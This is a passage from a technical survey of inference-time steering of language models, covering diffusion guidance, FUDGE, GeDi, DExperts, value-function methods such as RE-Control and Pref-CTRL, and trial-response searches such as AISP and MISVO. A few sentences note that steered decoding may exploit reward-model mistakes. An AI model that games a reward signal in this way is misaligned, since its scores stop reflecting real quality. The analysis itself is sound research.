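With $\lambda = 1$ nothing changes. Larger values amplify what the later layers add to the probe's rough prediction. The probe takes about 2% of the model's computation.

Repetition lowers perplexity, so Dilip and colleagues compared texts with equally varied vocabulary. In a continuous diffusion model with 652 million parameters, probe guidance reduced perplexity from 38 to 23. The guided samples read better but still contained contradictory phrases such as "more wealthy low-income families". In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, guidance also raised multiple-choice scores by 16.8 points on a yes-or-no reading test and 1.4 points on a harder test of social reasoning.

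Autoguidance had been difficult to apply to text, and the probes suggested why. Early in training, these models repeat phrases endlessly, then their vocabulary suddenly becomes more varied. Only weak models from before that change worked as guides. Steering away from such a model apparently steers the output away from repetition. This improves writing in general, but the formula has no term for topic or sentiment, so probe guidance cannot replace a classifier.

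### Control of today's large models

Developers have now built large diffusion language models, mainly because these models generate text quickly. Kuleshov and colleagues describe LLaDA, with versions from 8 to 100 billion parameters, NVIDIA's Nemotron Diffusion at up to 35 billion, and Google's Gemma Diffusion at 26 billion. Mercury, a commercial model, produces more than 1,000 tokens per second for each user. *A Survey on Diffusion Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists controllability among the advantages these models are widely believed to have.

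The evidence for precise control comes mostly from much smaller systems. Diffusion-LM's results on syntax trees came from a model with 80 million parameters and a dataset of short restaurant reviews, and Kim and Do's model had 330 million parameters. Schiff and colleagues tested their discrete guidance on DNA, molecules and images, not prose. The studies by Zhou and coauthors used a large model, but only strengthened its response to a prompt. Even with a learned schedule, LLaDA turned negative reviews positive only about 40% of the time. Zhou and Van de Cruys acknowledge that it still lags behind left-to-right models, and that strong guidance makes its output repetitive and less fluent.

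Large models also give up some of the ability to revise the whole text, because they write in blocks from left to right and use diffusion only within each block. This lets them produce text of any length and store finished blocks in a key-value cache. Kuleshov and colleagues give block sizes of 16 tokens for Nemotron Diffusion, 32 for LLaDA and 256 for Gemma Diffusion. A sentence usually fits in 32 tokens, but a requirement on a whole page spans many blocks, and the model fixes each block before starting the next. Gemma Diffusion's design seems best suited to guidance because it combines the largest blocks with uniform-state noise, which leaves every word in the block open to change.

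A hybrid of diffusion and left-to-right generation can keep global control by guiding a plan for the text instead of the words themselves. In *Stop-Think-AutoRegress*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) built a 956-million-parameter model that, after the prompt, uses 50 diffusion steps to produce a vector of 768 numbers summarising what comes next. A small classifier can steer this vector toward a sentiment or away from toxicity, and a decoder based on GPT-2 then writes the text from left to right. Lovelace and colleagues report a better balance of control and fluency than specialised steering methods. Guidance takes little compute because the classifier adjusts only one vector, which does not need to be rounded to words. However, a summary of meaning captures little of the exact wording, so this approach suits tone better than the syntax and length targets that Diffusion-LM could meet.

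## Predicting how unfinished text will turn out

The classifiers that guide diffusion models are trained on half-finished text, so they can evaluate it. A predictor can guide a left-to-right model in a similar way by estimating, from the words so far, how the finished text will score.

Suppose two words, A and B, are equally likely to come next. The model has a 10% chance of finishing with an acceptable text after A and a 90% chance after B. Out of 1,000 unsteered texts, about 50 acceptable ones start with A and about 450 start with B. So 10% of the steered texts should start with A and 90% with B.

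A program that enforces the requirement only at the end gets these proportions wrong. It picks A or B with equal probability, then rewrites the ending until it is acceptable, so every text passes but half of them start with A. Discarding the whole text after each failure would give the right proportions, but it would take an average of two attempts per text here, and a thousand if only one text in a thousand were acceptable. Sequential Monte Carlo corrects bad choices later by copying the better drafts over the worse ones. With a good predictor, the program can pick A and B in the right proportions from the start.

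### Multiplying by the chance of success

Bayes' rule gives the correct probability of the next token:

$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, a) = \frac{p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\; p(a \mid x_{\le t})}{p(a \mid x_{<t})}$$

Here $p(a \mid x_{\le t})$ is the chance that the finished text will have the attribute if the base model writes the rest. The denominator is the same for every candidate token, so the rule multiplies each token's probability by the chance of getting the attribute once that token is added, then rescales the results to add up to 1. For A and B, the products are $0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05$ and $0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$, which rescale to 10% and 90%.

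Following this rule at every token produces exactly the target distribution over whole texts. When we multiply the steps, each denominator cancels the success factor from the step before, which leaves $p(x)\,p(a \mid x)/p(a)$. With a perfect predictor, we would not need to revise drafts or keep several of them.

The rule also handles "The meal was not", which could continue with "worth the price" or "to be missed". The base model produces the first six times out of seven, so the chance of a positive review after "not" is $\frac{6}{7} \times 0.1 + \frac{1}{7} \times 0.9 = 0.21$. After "decent", it is 0.5. Multiplying by the base probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 gives 0.15 for both words, so each correctly gets a probability of 0.5. A classifier for finished text might give "The meal was not" a score of only 0.02, which would cut the probability of "not" to about 9%. The weighted decoding that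 did so badly against PPLM on sentiment used a classifier this way.

### FUDGE, GeDi and DExperts

In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) trained a small classifier to predict the success factor directly. They cut each labelled text short at every possible point and kept the label of the complete text, so a ten-word positive review becomes ten training examples, all labelled positive. If 21% of the training texts that start with "The meal was not" turn out positive, the classifier does best by predicting 0.21 for that opening. Ideally the training texts come from the base model itself, since the factor depends on what that model would write next. For their poetry experiment, Yang and Klein trained on 10 million passages sampled from GPT-2.

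The poetry task was to complete the closing couplets of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets. Given the first line, GPT-2 had to write a second line that was in iambic pentameter, rhymed with the first and ended a sentence. FUDGE used a separate predictor for each requirement and added their log-probabilities to the logits. It met all three requirements 44% of the time, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned GPT-2 and zero for PPLM. In one couplet, FUDGE needed a rhyme for "fear" and had three syllables left. It wrote "pretty" first, so that "clear" would fall on the tenth syllable. (Shakespeare's own lines passed only 45% of the time, because the automatic checker rejects archaic pronunciations and loose rhymes.)

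Looking ahead may not fully explain FUDGE's advantage over PPLM. Yang and Klein suspect that PPLM failed because its classifier uses GPT-2's last hidden layer, from which information about metre and rhyme is hard to extract. FUDGE's predictors instead use the text itself as input.

FUDGE has to run its classifier on every candidate token, so Yang and Klein considered only the 200 most likely. GeDi avoids this because its small language model, trained on labelled text, covers the whole vocabulary at once. If the desired class $c$ and the undesired class $\bar c$ are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

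$$p(c \mid x_{\le t}) = \frac{P(x_{\le t} \mid c)}{P(x_{\le t} \mid c) + P(x_{\le t} \mid \bar c)}$$

Since the labels describe complete texts, this is also a forecast, but it reflects how texts in the training data continue rather than what the base model would write. A model trained on film reviews might give "cinematic" a probability of 0.02 as the first word in both classes, which makes its factor 0.5. If "dull" has a probability of 0.001 in positive reviews and 0.009 in negative ones, its factor is 0.1. Comparing the classes therefore cancels most of the bias toward film vocabulary.

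Krause and colleagues raised the factor to a power greater than 1 to steer more strongly. Human raters scored GPT-2's continuations of provocative internet comments from 1 (non-toxic) to 3 (toxic). GeDi lowered the average score from 1.45 to 1.17 without reducing linguistic quality.

DExperts adds a multiple of the difference between two small models' logits, which is the same as multiplying each token's probability by

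$$\left(\frac{P^+(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{P^-(x_t \mid x_{<t})}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $P^+$ and $P^-$ are the probabilities from the models of desirable and undesirable text. By Bayes' rule, their ratio is the factor by which the token changes the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). Odds differ more sharply than probabilities. The odds are 1 to 9 after A and 9 to 1 after B, so with $\alpha = 1$ and perfectly trained experts, DExperts would choose A only 1.2% of the time instead of 10%. Liu and colleagues used a stronger setting, $\alpha = 2$, against toxicity. To keep the text readable, they allowed only tokens on the base model's shortlist. The chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 52.0% to 12.8%, compared with 21.7% for GeDi.

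### Value functions and the Bellman equation

If the goal is a high reward, the predictor estimates a score instead of a probability. The value function $V(x_{\le t})$ is the average reward the finished text would get if the base model wrote the rest. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, chose each token to raise this value, with a KL penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the next-token probabilities. They proved that the best rule is

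$$q(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \propto p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\, \exp\!\big(V(x_{\le t})/\lambda\big)$$

This rule resembles the exact next-token rule for the KL-regularised optimum over whole texts, but it averages the rewards before taking the exponential instead of after. The order matters when steering is strong. With a reward of 1 for acceptable texts, 0 for other texts and $\lambda = 0.25$, the exact rule chooses A 11% of the time, and the value-function rule chooses it 4% of the time. As $\lambda$ shrinks further, the exact rule's probability of choosing A approaches the correct 10%, while the value-function rule's approaches 0%. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that their token-by-token objective is more restrictive than the whole-text one.

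We could train a value function as Yang and Klein trained their classifier, by predicting the final reward from every prefix of a sampled text. These targets are noisy, because the same opening can lead to a good ending in one sample and a bad one in the next. The Bellman equation offers another way:

$$V(x_{\le t}) = \begin{cases} \sum_j p(j \mid x_{\le t})\, V(x_{\le t}, j) & \text{if the text is unfinished} \\ r(x) & \text{if it is finished} \end{cases}$$

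The value of an unfinished text is the average of its values one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities. For the restaurant review, we can use the classifier's score as the reward. The value is 0.21 after "not" and 0.5 after "decent", so before either word it is $0.7 \times 0.21 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.30$. During training, the network's own estimates for the next position serve as targets for the current one. The actual rewards are used only at the ends of texts, and their influence spreads to earlier positions as training continues.

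Mudgal and colleagues got their best results by using the value function to choose among short blocks of text. The model generated $K$ candidate blocks, kept the one with the highest value and continued from there. When the reward was the length of the reply, six candidates per block matched the results of choosing the best of 50 complete replies.

The method worked less well for helpfulness and harmlessness. Steering token by token gave little improvement. Choosing among blocks helped substantially but didn't match choosing among complete replies. The value function was probably not accurate enough. Given pairs of replies that people had ranked, it picked the preferred one 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model that supplied its training scores. Both figures are for complete replies, and predicting from an unfinished reply is harder.

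### RE-Control

RE-Control, the method of Kong and colleagues, uses the gradient of a value function to choose the input $u_t$ in their description of the model as a stochastic dynamical system. In principle the controller can change any part of the state, including the key-value cache, but in the experiments it changed only $o_t$, the output of the last layer:

$$x_t \sim \mathrm{softmax}\big(W(o_t + u_t)\big)$$

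where $W$ is the matrix that converts the last layer's output into logits.

To train the value function, Kong and colleagues sampled one response from the unsteered model for each training prompt and scored it with a reward model. They then trained a network with two or three layers to predict the score from $o_t$ at every token. The target was the reward at the last token and, at every earlier token, the network's own prediction for the next state in the sampled response. These targets follow the Bellman equation, with one sampled token in place of the average over all possible tokens.

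To generate a response, RE-Control repeats the following for each token:

1. The base model computes $o_t$ as usual, and $u_t$ starts at zero.
2. The value network computes the gradient of the predicted reward at $o_t + u_t$.
3. The controller takes a small step in that direction, $u_t \leftarrow u_t + \alpha \nabla V(o_t + u_t)$, and repeats steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
4. The program draws a token using the changed state.

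RE-Control is closed-loop across tokens, because each push depends on the state the model has just reached. It resembles PPLM, but it computes gradients through a very small network rather than the whole language model, and its score is a forecast of the finished response.

The stated objective includes a penalty $\lambda\|u_t\|^2$ on the size of the push, but the update has no such term. Kong and colleagues instead keep the steps small and few, which they call implicit regularisation. If the value function has a constant slope $g$, then $n$ steps of size $\alpha$ give $u_t = n\alpha g$. Maximising $V(o_t + u_t) - \lambda\|u_t\|^2$ gives $u_t = g/(2\lambda)$, so the two agree when $n\alpha = 1/(2\lambda)$. On one model they used 30 steps of size 0.5, which corresponds to $\lambda = 1/30$. The two no longer match if the slope changes between steps. If the slope gets steeper, the updates get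 larger, with no penalty to limit them.

Optimal control normally uses policy iteration, which alternates between estimating the value of the current way of acting and using those estimates to improve the actions. RE-Control performs only one round, so its value function predicts what would happen if the *unsteered* model wrote the rest, even though the controller will go on steering.

This can lead to a poor choice. Suppose token C always leads to a reward of 0.5, while after token D the unsteered model gets a reward of 1 in 30% of texts and 0 in the rest. The value function scores C at 0.5 and D at 0.3, so RE-Control favours C. But if the controller can steer the later tokens well, D is the better choice. A second round, using responses from the steered model, could reveal this. Kong and colleagues stopped after one round to stay close to the original model, and suggest more rounds as future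 work. The exact KL-regularised rule needs only the base model's continuations, because taking the exponential of the reward before averaging already gives extra weight to rare good endings.

Kong and colleagues suggest that changing activations is more flexible than changing token probabilities. That could be true if the controller also changed the cache. In these experiments, however, it changes only the last layer's output, which adds $W u_t$ to the logits and directly affects only the next token's probabilities. Later tokens depend on the change only through the sampled token. RE-Control is therefore another way to reweight tokens in these experiments, with the added restriction that a single vector has to produce all the changes to the logits.

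### The tests on dialogue

The main test used HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful of two replies. GPT-4 compared the model's reply with the one people had preferred, for 300 prompts, and the win rate is the share in which it rated the model's reply higher. The average reward comes from the reward model that RE-Control was trying to satisfy. The HH-RLHF figures in the 2024 conference paper are the same as those in Kong and colleagues' earlier preprint:

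| Method | Vicuna-7B win rate | Reward | Hours | Falcon-7B win rate | Reward | Hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsteered | 57.6% | 5.89 | 0.60 | 42.3% | 3.44 | 0.67 |
| Fixed vector | 64.3% | 5.91 | 0.65 | 52.6% | 3.45 | 0.56 |
| Prompt | 66.0% | 5.91 | 0.69 | 52.3% | 4.01 | 0.59 |
| Prefix-scored decoding | 74.6% | 6.11 | 32.13 | 49.6% | 4.40 | 48.13 |
| RE-Control | 75.6% | 6.21 | 0.85 | 58.0% | 3.51 | 1.93 |
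| RE-Control and prompt | 80.3% | 6.27 | 0.93 | 62.6% | 4.08 | 2.00 |

Prefix-scored decoding is a version of controlled decoding that applies RE-Control's value network to ten candidate tokens at a time. On Vicuna-7B, RE-Control leads it by three prompts out of 300, so the two are about equally good. RE-Control has a much larger lead over prompting alone, which used a prompt describing an assistant that gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers". Combining RE-Control with this prompt raises the win rate by 14 points over the prompt alone.

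RE-Control is clearly faster than prefix-scored decoding, but part of the difference in hours is because it processed about 30 prompts at once on Vicuna-7B, which the controlled-decoding code could not do. In a comparison without this advantage, where each method took about 155 minutes, RE-Control's win rate was 75% and controlled decoding's was 62%.

The results on Falcon-7B are harder to interpret because average reward and win rate ranked the methods differently. RE-Control raised the average reward by only 0.07, compared with 0.57 for the prompt, but had a higher win rate. Prefix-scored decoding had the highest reward, but its win rate was lower than the prompt's and its text was more repetitive. The preprint suggests that this method may have exploited the reward model's mistakes.

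That doesn't explain why RE-Control's replies won so often when their reward was hardly any higher. GPT-4 may have rated longer explanations higher, since it was instructed to consider the level of detail. In one published example, a user asks for a gun to carry without a permit. Both versions of the model refuse, but the unsteered one uses a single sentence, while RE-Control adds a paragraph about the law and safety. In another, the unsteered reply stops after "It is not", while RE-Control's goes on to explain why insurance fraud is illegal. More complete replies are an improvement, but they may not be much safer.

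The conference version adds a second dataset, Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), which contains questions and answers from Reddit. On SHP, RE-Control raised Llama3-8B's win rate from 56.3% to 71.0%, compared with 59.6% for prompting and 64.0% for prefix-scored decoding. Combining RE-Control with the prompt raised it to 77.0%. So RE-Control's gains are not specific to Vicuna or to conversations about harmful requests.

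Strong steering still ruins the text. When Kong and colleagues increased the step size, the reward rose at first and then fell. When they increased the number of steps, it rose, fell and rose again, while diversity and coherence scores dropped almost to zero. The value network was trained only on states that the unsteered model produces, so it can give high scores to states that correspond to no sensible text. PPLM's classifier had the same weakness. If a method tunes its steering on responses sampled from the steered model, this damage shows up during tuning, but RE-Control relies on people choosing a suitable step size and number of steps in advance.

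### Pref-CTRL

HH-RLHF and SHP record which of two replies people preferred, but RE-Control's value network learns only from a reward model's scores for single responses. Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2026), in *Pref-CTRL*, added two terms to the training loss to make use of the pairs. Write $s^+$ and $s^-$ for the model's final states after reading the preferred and rejected replies, and $s$ for its final state after its own response. The new terms are

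$$-\log \sigma\big(V(s^+) - V(s^-)\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \big(V(s) - V(s^+)\big)^2$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. The first, the margin term, pushes the two values apart. It is 0.69 when they are equal and 0.13 when the preferred reply leads by 2. The second, which Ashrafi and colleagues call a regulariser, keeps the value of the model's own response close to that of the preferred reply. Generation works exactly as in RE-Control.

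The regulariser conflicts with the original loss whenever the model's own response is worse than the preferred reply. The original loss trains the value to match the reward for that response, while the regulariser moves it toward the preferred reply's value. The trained network's output is therefore no longer a pure estimate of expected reward. This may not matter much for steering, which uses only the slope of the value function.

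Ashrafi and colleagues tested Pref-CTRL on 1,000 prompts from each dataset, with three language models as judges. The win rates are again against the reply that people preferred:

| Dataset and model | Judge | RE-Control | Pref-CTRL | Fine-tuning (DPO) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SHP, Vicuna-7B | Llama | 66.8% | 73.5% | 71.8% |
| | DeepSeek | 66.7% | 70.0% | 70.7% |
| | GPT | 53.5% | 53.7% | 56.3% |
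| SHP, Hermes3-8B | Llama | 79.8% | 80.4% | 83.5% |
| | DeepSeek | 74.8% | 76.4% | 79.1% |
| | GPT | 60.9% | 61.4% | 65.8% |
| HH-RLHF, Vicuna-7B | Llama | 81.9% | 82.9% | 85.1% |
| | DeepSeek | 85.4% | 85.6% | 89.0% |
| | GPT | 73.3% | 74.6% | 81.2% |
| HH-RLHF, Hermes3-8B | Llama | 85.5% | 85.7% | 86.8% |
| | DeepSeek | 84.0% | 84.3% | 78.7% |
| | GPT | 73.1% | 73.6% | 75.8% |

Pref-CTRL beats RE-Control in all twelve comparisons, but by less than one point in seven of them. The largest gain, 6.7 points, comes from one judge, and with GPT as the judge there was almost no difference between the same two sets of replies. The paper marks even a gain of 0.2 points as statistically significant, but that is a net difference of two prompts in 1,000, which could easily be chance. Pref-CTRL's consistent lead suggests that the new terms help a little, though the twelve comparisons aren't independent,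 since the judges scored the same replies.

Neither the margin term nor the regulariser gave consistent gains on its own. The margin term alone lowered some win rates on HH-RLHF, including one from 85.4% to 82.5%, which Ashrafi and colleagues attribute to over-optimisation. Adding the regulariser reversed these losses.

The last column also helps in judging RE-Control. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes the model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Kong and colleagues found that RE-Control earned a higher average reward than DPO on Vicuna-7B (6.21 against 6.05), and called their method a competitive alternative to fine-tuning. In the newer tests, DPO has a higher win rate than RE-Control in eleven of twelve comparisons and a higher one than Pref-CTRL in ten. Steering leaves the model's weights unchanged, which is an advantage, but anyone who can fine-tune the model would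 probably get better replies that way.

On HH-RLHF with Hermes3-8B, Pref-CTRL also beat best-of-$N$ reranking with all three judges, by 0.4 to 5.4 points. It was about level with CAST, which adds a fixed vector to the activations only when the prompt meets a condition, though CAST scored slightly higher with two of the three judges. When Ashrafi and colleagues applied the trained value networks to other datasets, Pref-CTRL still beat RE-Control by about two points.

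Ashrafi and colleagues list three limitations. The step size and number of steps need careful tuning and may have to change between domains. The value network depends on a fixed reward model and on labelled pairs, so it may not capture qualities missing from the training data. They also tested only single replies, and longer conversations or documents may require changes to the method.

The paper's opening example shows how modest the effect can be. A user asks about sneaking into a cinema after it closes. The baseline reply explains how and advises the user not to get caught. Pref-CTRL's reply also begins with "Yes", but then warns about security and the police and recommends following the rules.

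### Steering only where it matters

Most of these methods intervene at every token, although many tokens make no difference to the outcome. If every candidate token has the same chance of success, multiplying by that chance leaves the probabilities unchanged. But an imperfect predictor will still score the candidates slightly differently, which changes the text for no benefit. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) adds a gate that applies the value function only at tokens likely to affect the outcome and leaves the base model unchanged elsewhere. In the example with A and B, the gate would have to open at the first token, because the important choice happens there, before the ending.

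Steering can also vary in strength from token to token. *Toward Stable Value Alignment* (2026) describes a separate module that reads the model's hidden states at every step and computes a correction from a discriminator's gradient. The correction grows when the text drifts toward unwanted content and weakens when the text is safe. The module passes the correction to the model through extra "bridge tokens" instead of adding it directly to a hidden state.

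Sometimes the goal is a moderate score, as when someone wants a fairly formal email rather than the most formal one possible. *Precise Attribute Intensity Control in Large Language Models via Targeted Representation Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trains a value function to predict how strongly the finished text will show an attribute, then steers toward a chosen level, weakening the attribute if the prediction is too high. Penalising scores above the target also removes one incentive to exploit the predictor's mistakes.

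## Searching for a push with trial responses

RE-Control needs a trained value network before it can steer a model, and training one for the SHP dataset took 349,000 prompts. A search with trial responses avoids this training. It generates complete responses to the prompt being answered, scores them, and uses the scores to choose better vectors for the next batch. Because it scores finished responses, it doesn't need a network to predict how unfinished ones will turn out. It also doesn't need the reward's gradient, so the reward can be anything that returns a number, including the results of a program's tests. However, one answer may require hundreds of trial responses.

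### Best-of-N sampling

A simpler way to use hundreds of responses is best-of-$N$ sampling, which just keeps the one with the highest reward. Every candidate is an ordinary sample, so the output stays fairly close to the base model. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that its KL divergence from the base model is at most

$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

This limit is 4.5 for 256 responses and 5.9 for 1,024. It grows with the logarithm of the number of responses, so increasing it by 1 takes nearly three times as many. A search that learns from its early responses might reach high rewards sooner.

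### Averaging the noise that worked

Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models*, search by adding random noise to the pre-logit, the hidden state from which the output layer computes the logits. Their method, AISP, keeps a vector $u_t$ for each position in the response. These vectors start at zero, and each round has four steps:

1. Draw $n$ sets of noise vectors, with $v_t^i \sim \mathcal{N}(u_t, \sigma^2 I)$ at position $t$ of set $i$.
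2. Generate one response from each set, adding the noise to the pre-logits and always taking the token with the highest logit.
3. Score each response to get a reward $r_i$.
4. Replace $u_t$ with a weighted average of the noise vectors, $\sum_i w_i v_t^i$.

The weights add up to 1 and favour noise that led to high rewards:

$$w_i \propto \exp\!\Big(\frac{r_i}{\lambda} - \frac{1-\alpha}{\sigma^2}\sum_t u_t \cdot v_t^i\Big)$$

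Suppose three responses have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, with $\lambda = 1$. In the first round $u_t$ is zero, so the second term vanishes and the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first coordinate of the noise at some position was 0.4, $-0.2$ and $-0.6$ in the three responses, its new mean is 0.16. In the next round, AISP samples noise around that value. After the last round, it returns the best response from any round.

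The second term pulls the vectors toward zero. With $\alpha = 0$, it would fully correct for drawing noise around $u_t$ instead of zero, but Kanai and colleagues chose values of $\alpha$ between 0.999 and 0.99999, which nearly remove the term. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, all the weight goes to the best response, and a single round becomes best-of-$n$ sampling from noisy responses.

With 32 rounds of 32 responses, AISP earned a higher average reward than best-of-1,024 in all twelve combinations of three models, two reward models and two datasets. With 16 rounds, it beat best-of-512 in only seven, tied in two and lost in three. The largest percentage improvement Kanai and colleagues report, about 40%, is a rise from $-2.38$ to $-1.39$, but percentages mean little on a scale with an arbitrary zero. GPT-4's comparisons of the responses are more informative. AISP won more often than best-of-1,024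 in nine combinations, tied in two and lost in one. Its largest lead was 53% to 39%, with the rest draws.

On 100 prompts, raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 1 reduced the KL divergence from 141 to 19, while the average reward hardly changed (from $-2.15$ to $-2.12$). So most of the divergence at $\lambda = 0.1$ did not improve the reward.

### Replanning

AISP adapts a kind of model predictive control. A model predictive controller plans $H$ steps ahead, carries out the first part of the plan, then plans again from the new state. At step $t$ it looks for the actions that maximise reward within a moving window:

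$$\max_{a_t, \dots, a_{t+H-1}} \; \sum_{i=t}^{t+H-1} R(s_i, a_i)$$

Applied directly to text, this would fix the opening words before moving on to the rest. Kanai and colleagues found that fixing them early makes responses less varied, so AISP's window always covers the whole response.

*Test-Time Alignment for Large Language Models via Textual Model Predictive Control* (TMPC; Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) replans by changing the prompt instead of adding vectors. For a long answer, TMPC scores segments of a first draft and stores the good ones. It then prompts the model for three complete new answers that build on the stored segments, and repeats this for three rounds. The stored segments correspond to the steps already carried out, but the model can still reword them, so the moving window is mostly an analogy.

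With ten answers, TMPC did better than best-of-20 on long replies, according to both the reward model and GPT-4. It also found a program that passed every test for 61% of 500 short Python problems, more than best-of-35. TMPC received the results of the same tests that determined its score, so this figure measures how well it searches for a passing program, not how well it writes one unaided. A long reply took 108 seconds with TMPC, compared with 8 for the unsteered model.

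### Minimally Invasive Steering

Entesari and colleagues also learn one vector per position, but they estimate a gradient instead of averaging noise. Their method, MISVO, repeats these steps, starting with every $u_t$ at zero:

1. Sample $K$ responses from the model with the current vectors added to its pre-logits.
2. Score each response, and subtract the average reward of the other $K - 1$.
3. Estimate how changing each vector would change the expected reward.
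4. Move the vectors in that direction, minus a penalty for changing the token probabilities.

If $A_i$ is the difference from step 2, the estimate and the update are

$$g_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} A_i\, W^\top\big(e_{y_t^i} - p_t^i\big), \qquad u_t \leftarrow u_t + \eta\,(g_t - \lambda F_t u_t)$$

Here $p_t^i$ holds the token probabilities at position $t$ of response $i$, $e_{y_t^i}$ is a vector with 1 for the token written and 0 elsewhere, and $W$ is the output matrix. The difference $e_{y_t^i} - p_t^i$ is the direction in logit space that makes the written token more likely. The push is toward the tokens in good responses and away from those in bad ones.

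Suppose "good" and "bad" have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 at one position, and we sample one response with each word. The response with "good" gets a reward of 1, so its $A_i$ is $+1$. The response with "bad" gets 0, so its $A_i$ is $-1$. For "good", $e - p$ is $(0.7, -0.7)$, and for "bad" it is $(-0.3, 0.3)$. The average weighted by $A_i$ is $(0.5, -0.5)$. If the vector acts directly on the two logits, a step size of 0.1 changes them by $+0.05$ and $-0.05$, which raises the probability of "good" from 0.30 to 0.32.

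When all the responses have the same opening, the $A_i$ cancel and those positions get no push. After the opening, the responses differ in many words and it is unclear which ones produced the reward, so the method needs many responses to average out the noise.

### Why a vector's length is misleading

AISP's theoretical penalty is the KL divergence between two noise distributions with the same variance, which equals $\sum_t \|u_t\|^2 / (2\sigma^2)$. Like RE-Control's stated penalty, it therefore depends only on the lengths of the vectors, not on how much they change the token probabilities.

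Let $\delta = W u_t$ be the logit changes, $p$ the base probabilities and $p_u$ the steered ones. From the softmax formula, $\log(p_u/p)$ for token $j$ is $\delta_j - \log \mathbb{E}_p[e^\delta]$. Averaging over the steered probabilities gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_u \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{p_u}[\delta] - \log \mathbb{E}_p[e^\delta]$$

For small changes, the first term is about $\mathbb{E}_p[\delta] + \mathrm{Var}_p(\delta)$ and the second is about $\mathbb{E}_p[\delta] + \tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}_p(\delta)$. Subtracting them leaves

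$$\mathrm{KL}(p_u \,\|\, p) \approx \tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}_p(\delta) = \tfrac12\, u_t^\top F_t u_t, \qquad F_t = W^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p p^\top\big) W$$

$F_t$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the token probabilities are to a push in each direction. A push that raises every logit equally has zero variance, so it incurs no penalty, however long the vector is.

| Base probabilities | Logit changes | Estimated KL | True KL |
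| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | $+0.1$ and $-0.1$ | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | $+0.1$ and $-0.1$ | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | $+1$ and $-1$ | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | $-1$ and $+1$ | 0.02 | 0.08 |

The first two rows have logit changes of the same size, but the effect is 25 times larger when the model is uncertain. The last two show that the approximation is accurate only for small changes, and that it can be too high or too low for larger ones. In the last row, the push favours a token that is very unlikely under the base model, and the penalty is only about a quarter of the true divergence. This could matter in practice because strange text often begins with an unlikely token.

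MISVO computes the matrix $F_t$ from its first batch of responses, when the vectors are still zero, and reuses it in every later round. It also leaves out how an early push changes the context of later tokens. Entesari and colleagues prove that the resulting error in the gradient shrinks with the square of the vectors' size, but this gives no guarantee for large pushes. In one test, recalculating $F_t$ each round gave slightly lower rewards than reusing it (8.92 against 9.26).

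### The tests on four models

Entesari and colleagues compared MISVO, AISP and best-of-$N$ on 500 prompts from SHP and 120 programming problems from the MBPP+ benchmark. Each method generated 256 responses per prompt for the two smaller models and 1,024 for the others. The first three columns of results give the average reward on SHP, and the last three give the percentage of unit tests passed, with the better of two settings for AISP.

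| Model | Best-of-$N$, SHP | AISP, SHP | MISVO, SHP | Best-of-$N$, code | AISP, code | MISVO, code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LFM2.5 1.2B | 8.70 | 9.09 | 9.29 | 70.3 | 67.5 | 73.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 9.10 | 9.27 | 9.56 | 73.9 | 74.2 | 76.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.78 | 11.07 | 10.80 | 73.3 | 70.8 | 73.3 |
| Phi-4 14B | 9.81 | 10.00 | 10.25 | – | – | – |

MISVO has the highest mean in six of the seven settings, counting a tie with best-of-$N$ on code with Llama. Its lead on code is small compared with the variation between runs. On the smallest model, MISVO led by 3.6 points, and its standard deviation was 2.7. AISP may also have been at a disadvantage, since Entesari and colleagues kept some of its hyperparameters fixed, while Kanai and colleagues tuned them for each combination of model and reward.

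All these figures are best-so-far rewards, the highest reward among the responses generated for a prompt. This is a fair measure if a user will receive only that response. But because it can never fall as the search continues, it doesn't show whether the steered model has improved. The average reward within each round does show this. On SHP with the smallest model, this average rose under MISVO but fell in AISP's later rounds, which Entesari and colleagues say is consistent with steering too hard.

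They also measured divergence for this model on 100 prompts. Removing the penalty made the final vectors 40% longer, but it more than tripled the KL divergence, from 47.5 to 162, and lowered the reward from 9.60 to 9.31. AISP's divergence was 304. A penalty on plain length kept the divergence below 1 but gave a reward of 8.39, below best-of-256's 8.89. The paper reports only one strength for that penalty, so a weaker one might have done better.

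MISVO is therefore minimally invasive only compared with other steering methods. Best-of-256 can't diverge by more than 4.5, about a tenth of MISVO's figure. The gap is large, although the two numbers aren't exactly comparable because Entesari and colleagues measured divergence on text written by the unsteered model.

### Why the ideal distribution is out of reach

Even with unlimited trial responses, these vectors generally couldn't reproduce $q^*$. Each vector has only a few thousand numbers, too few to set the logits of a large vocabulary independently. Each is also tied to a position and stays the same whatever the model has written before that position.

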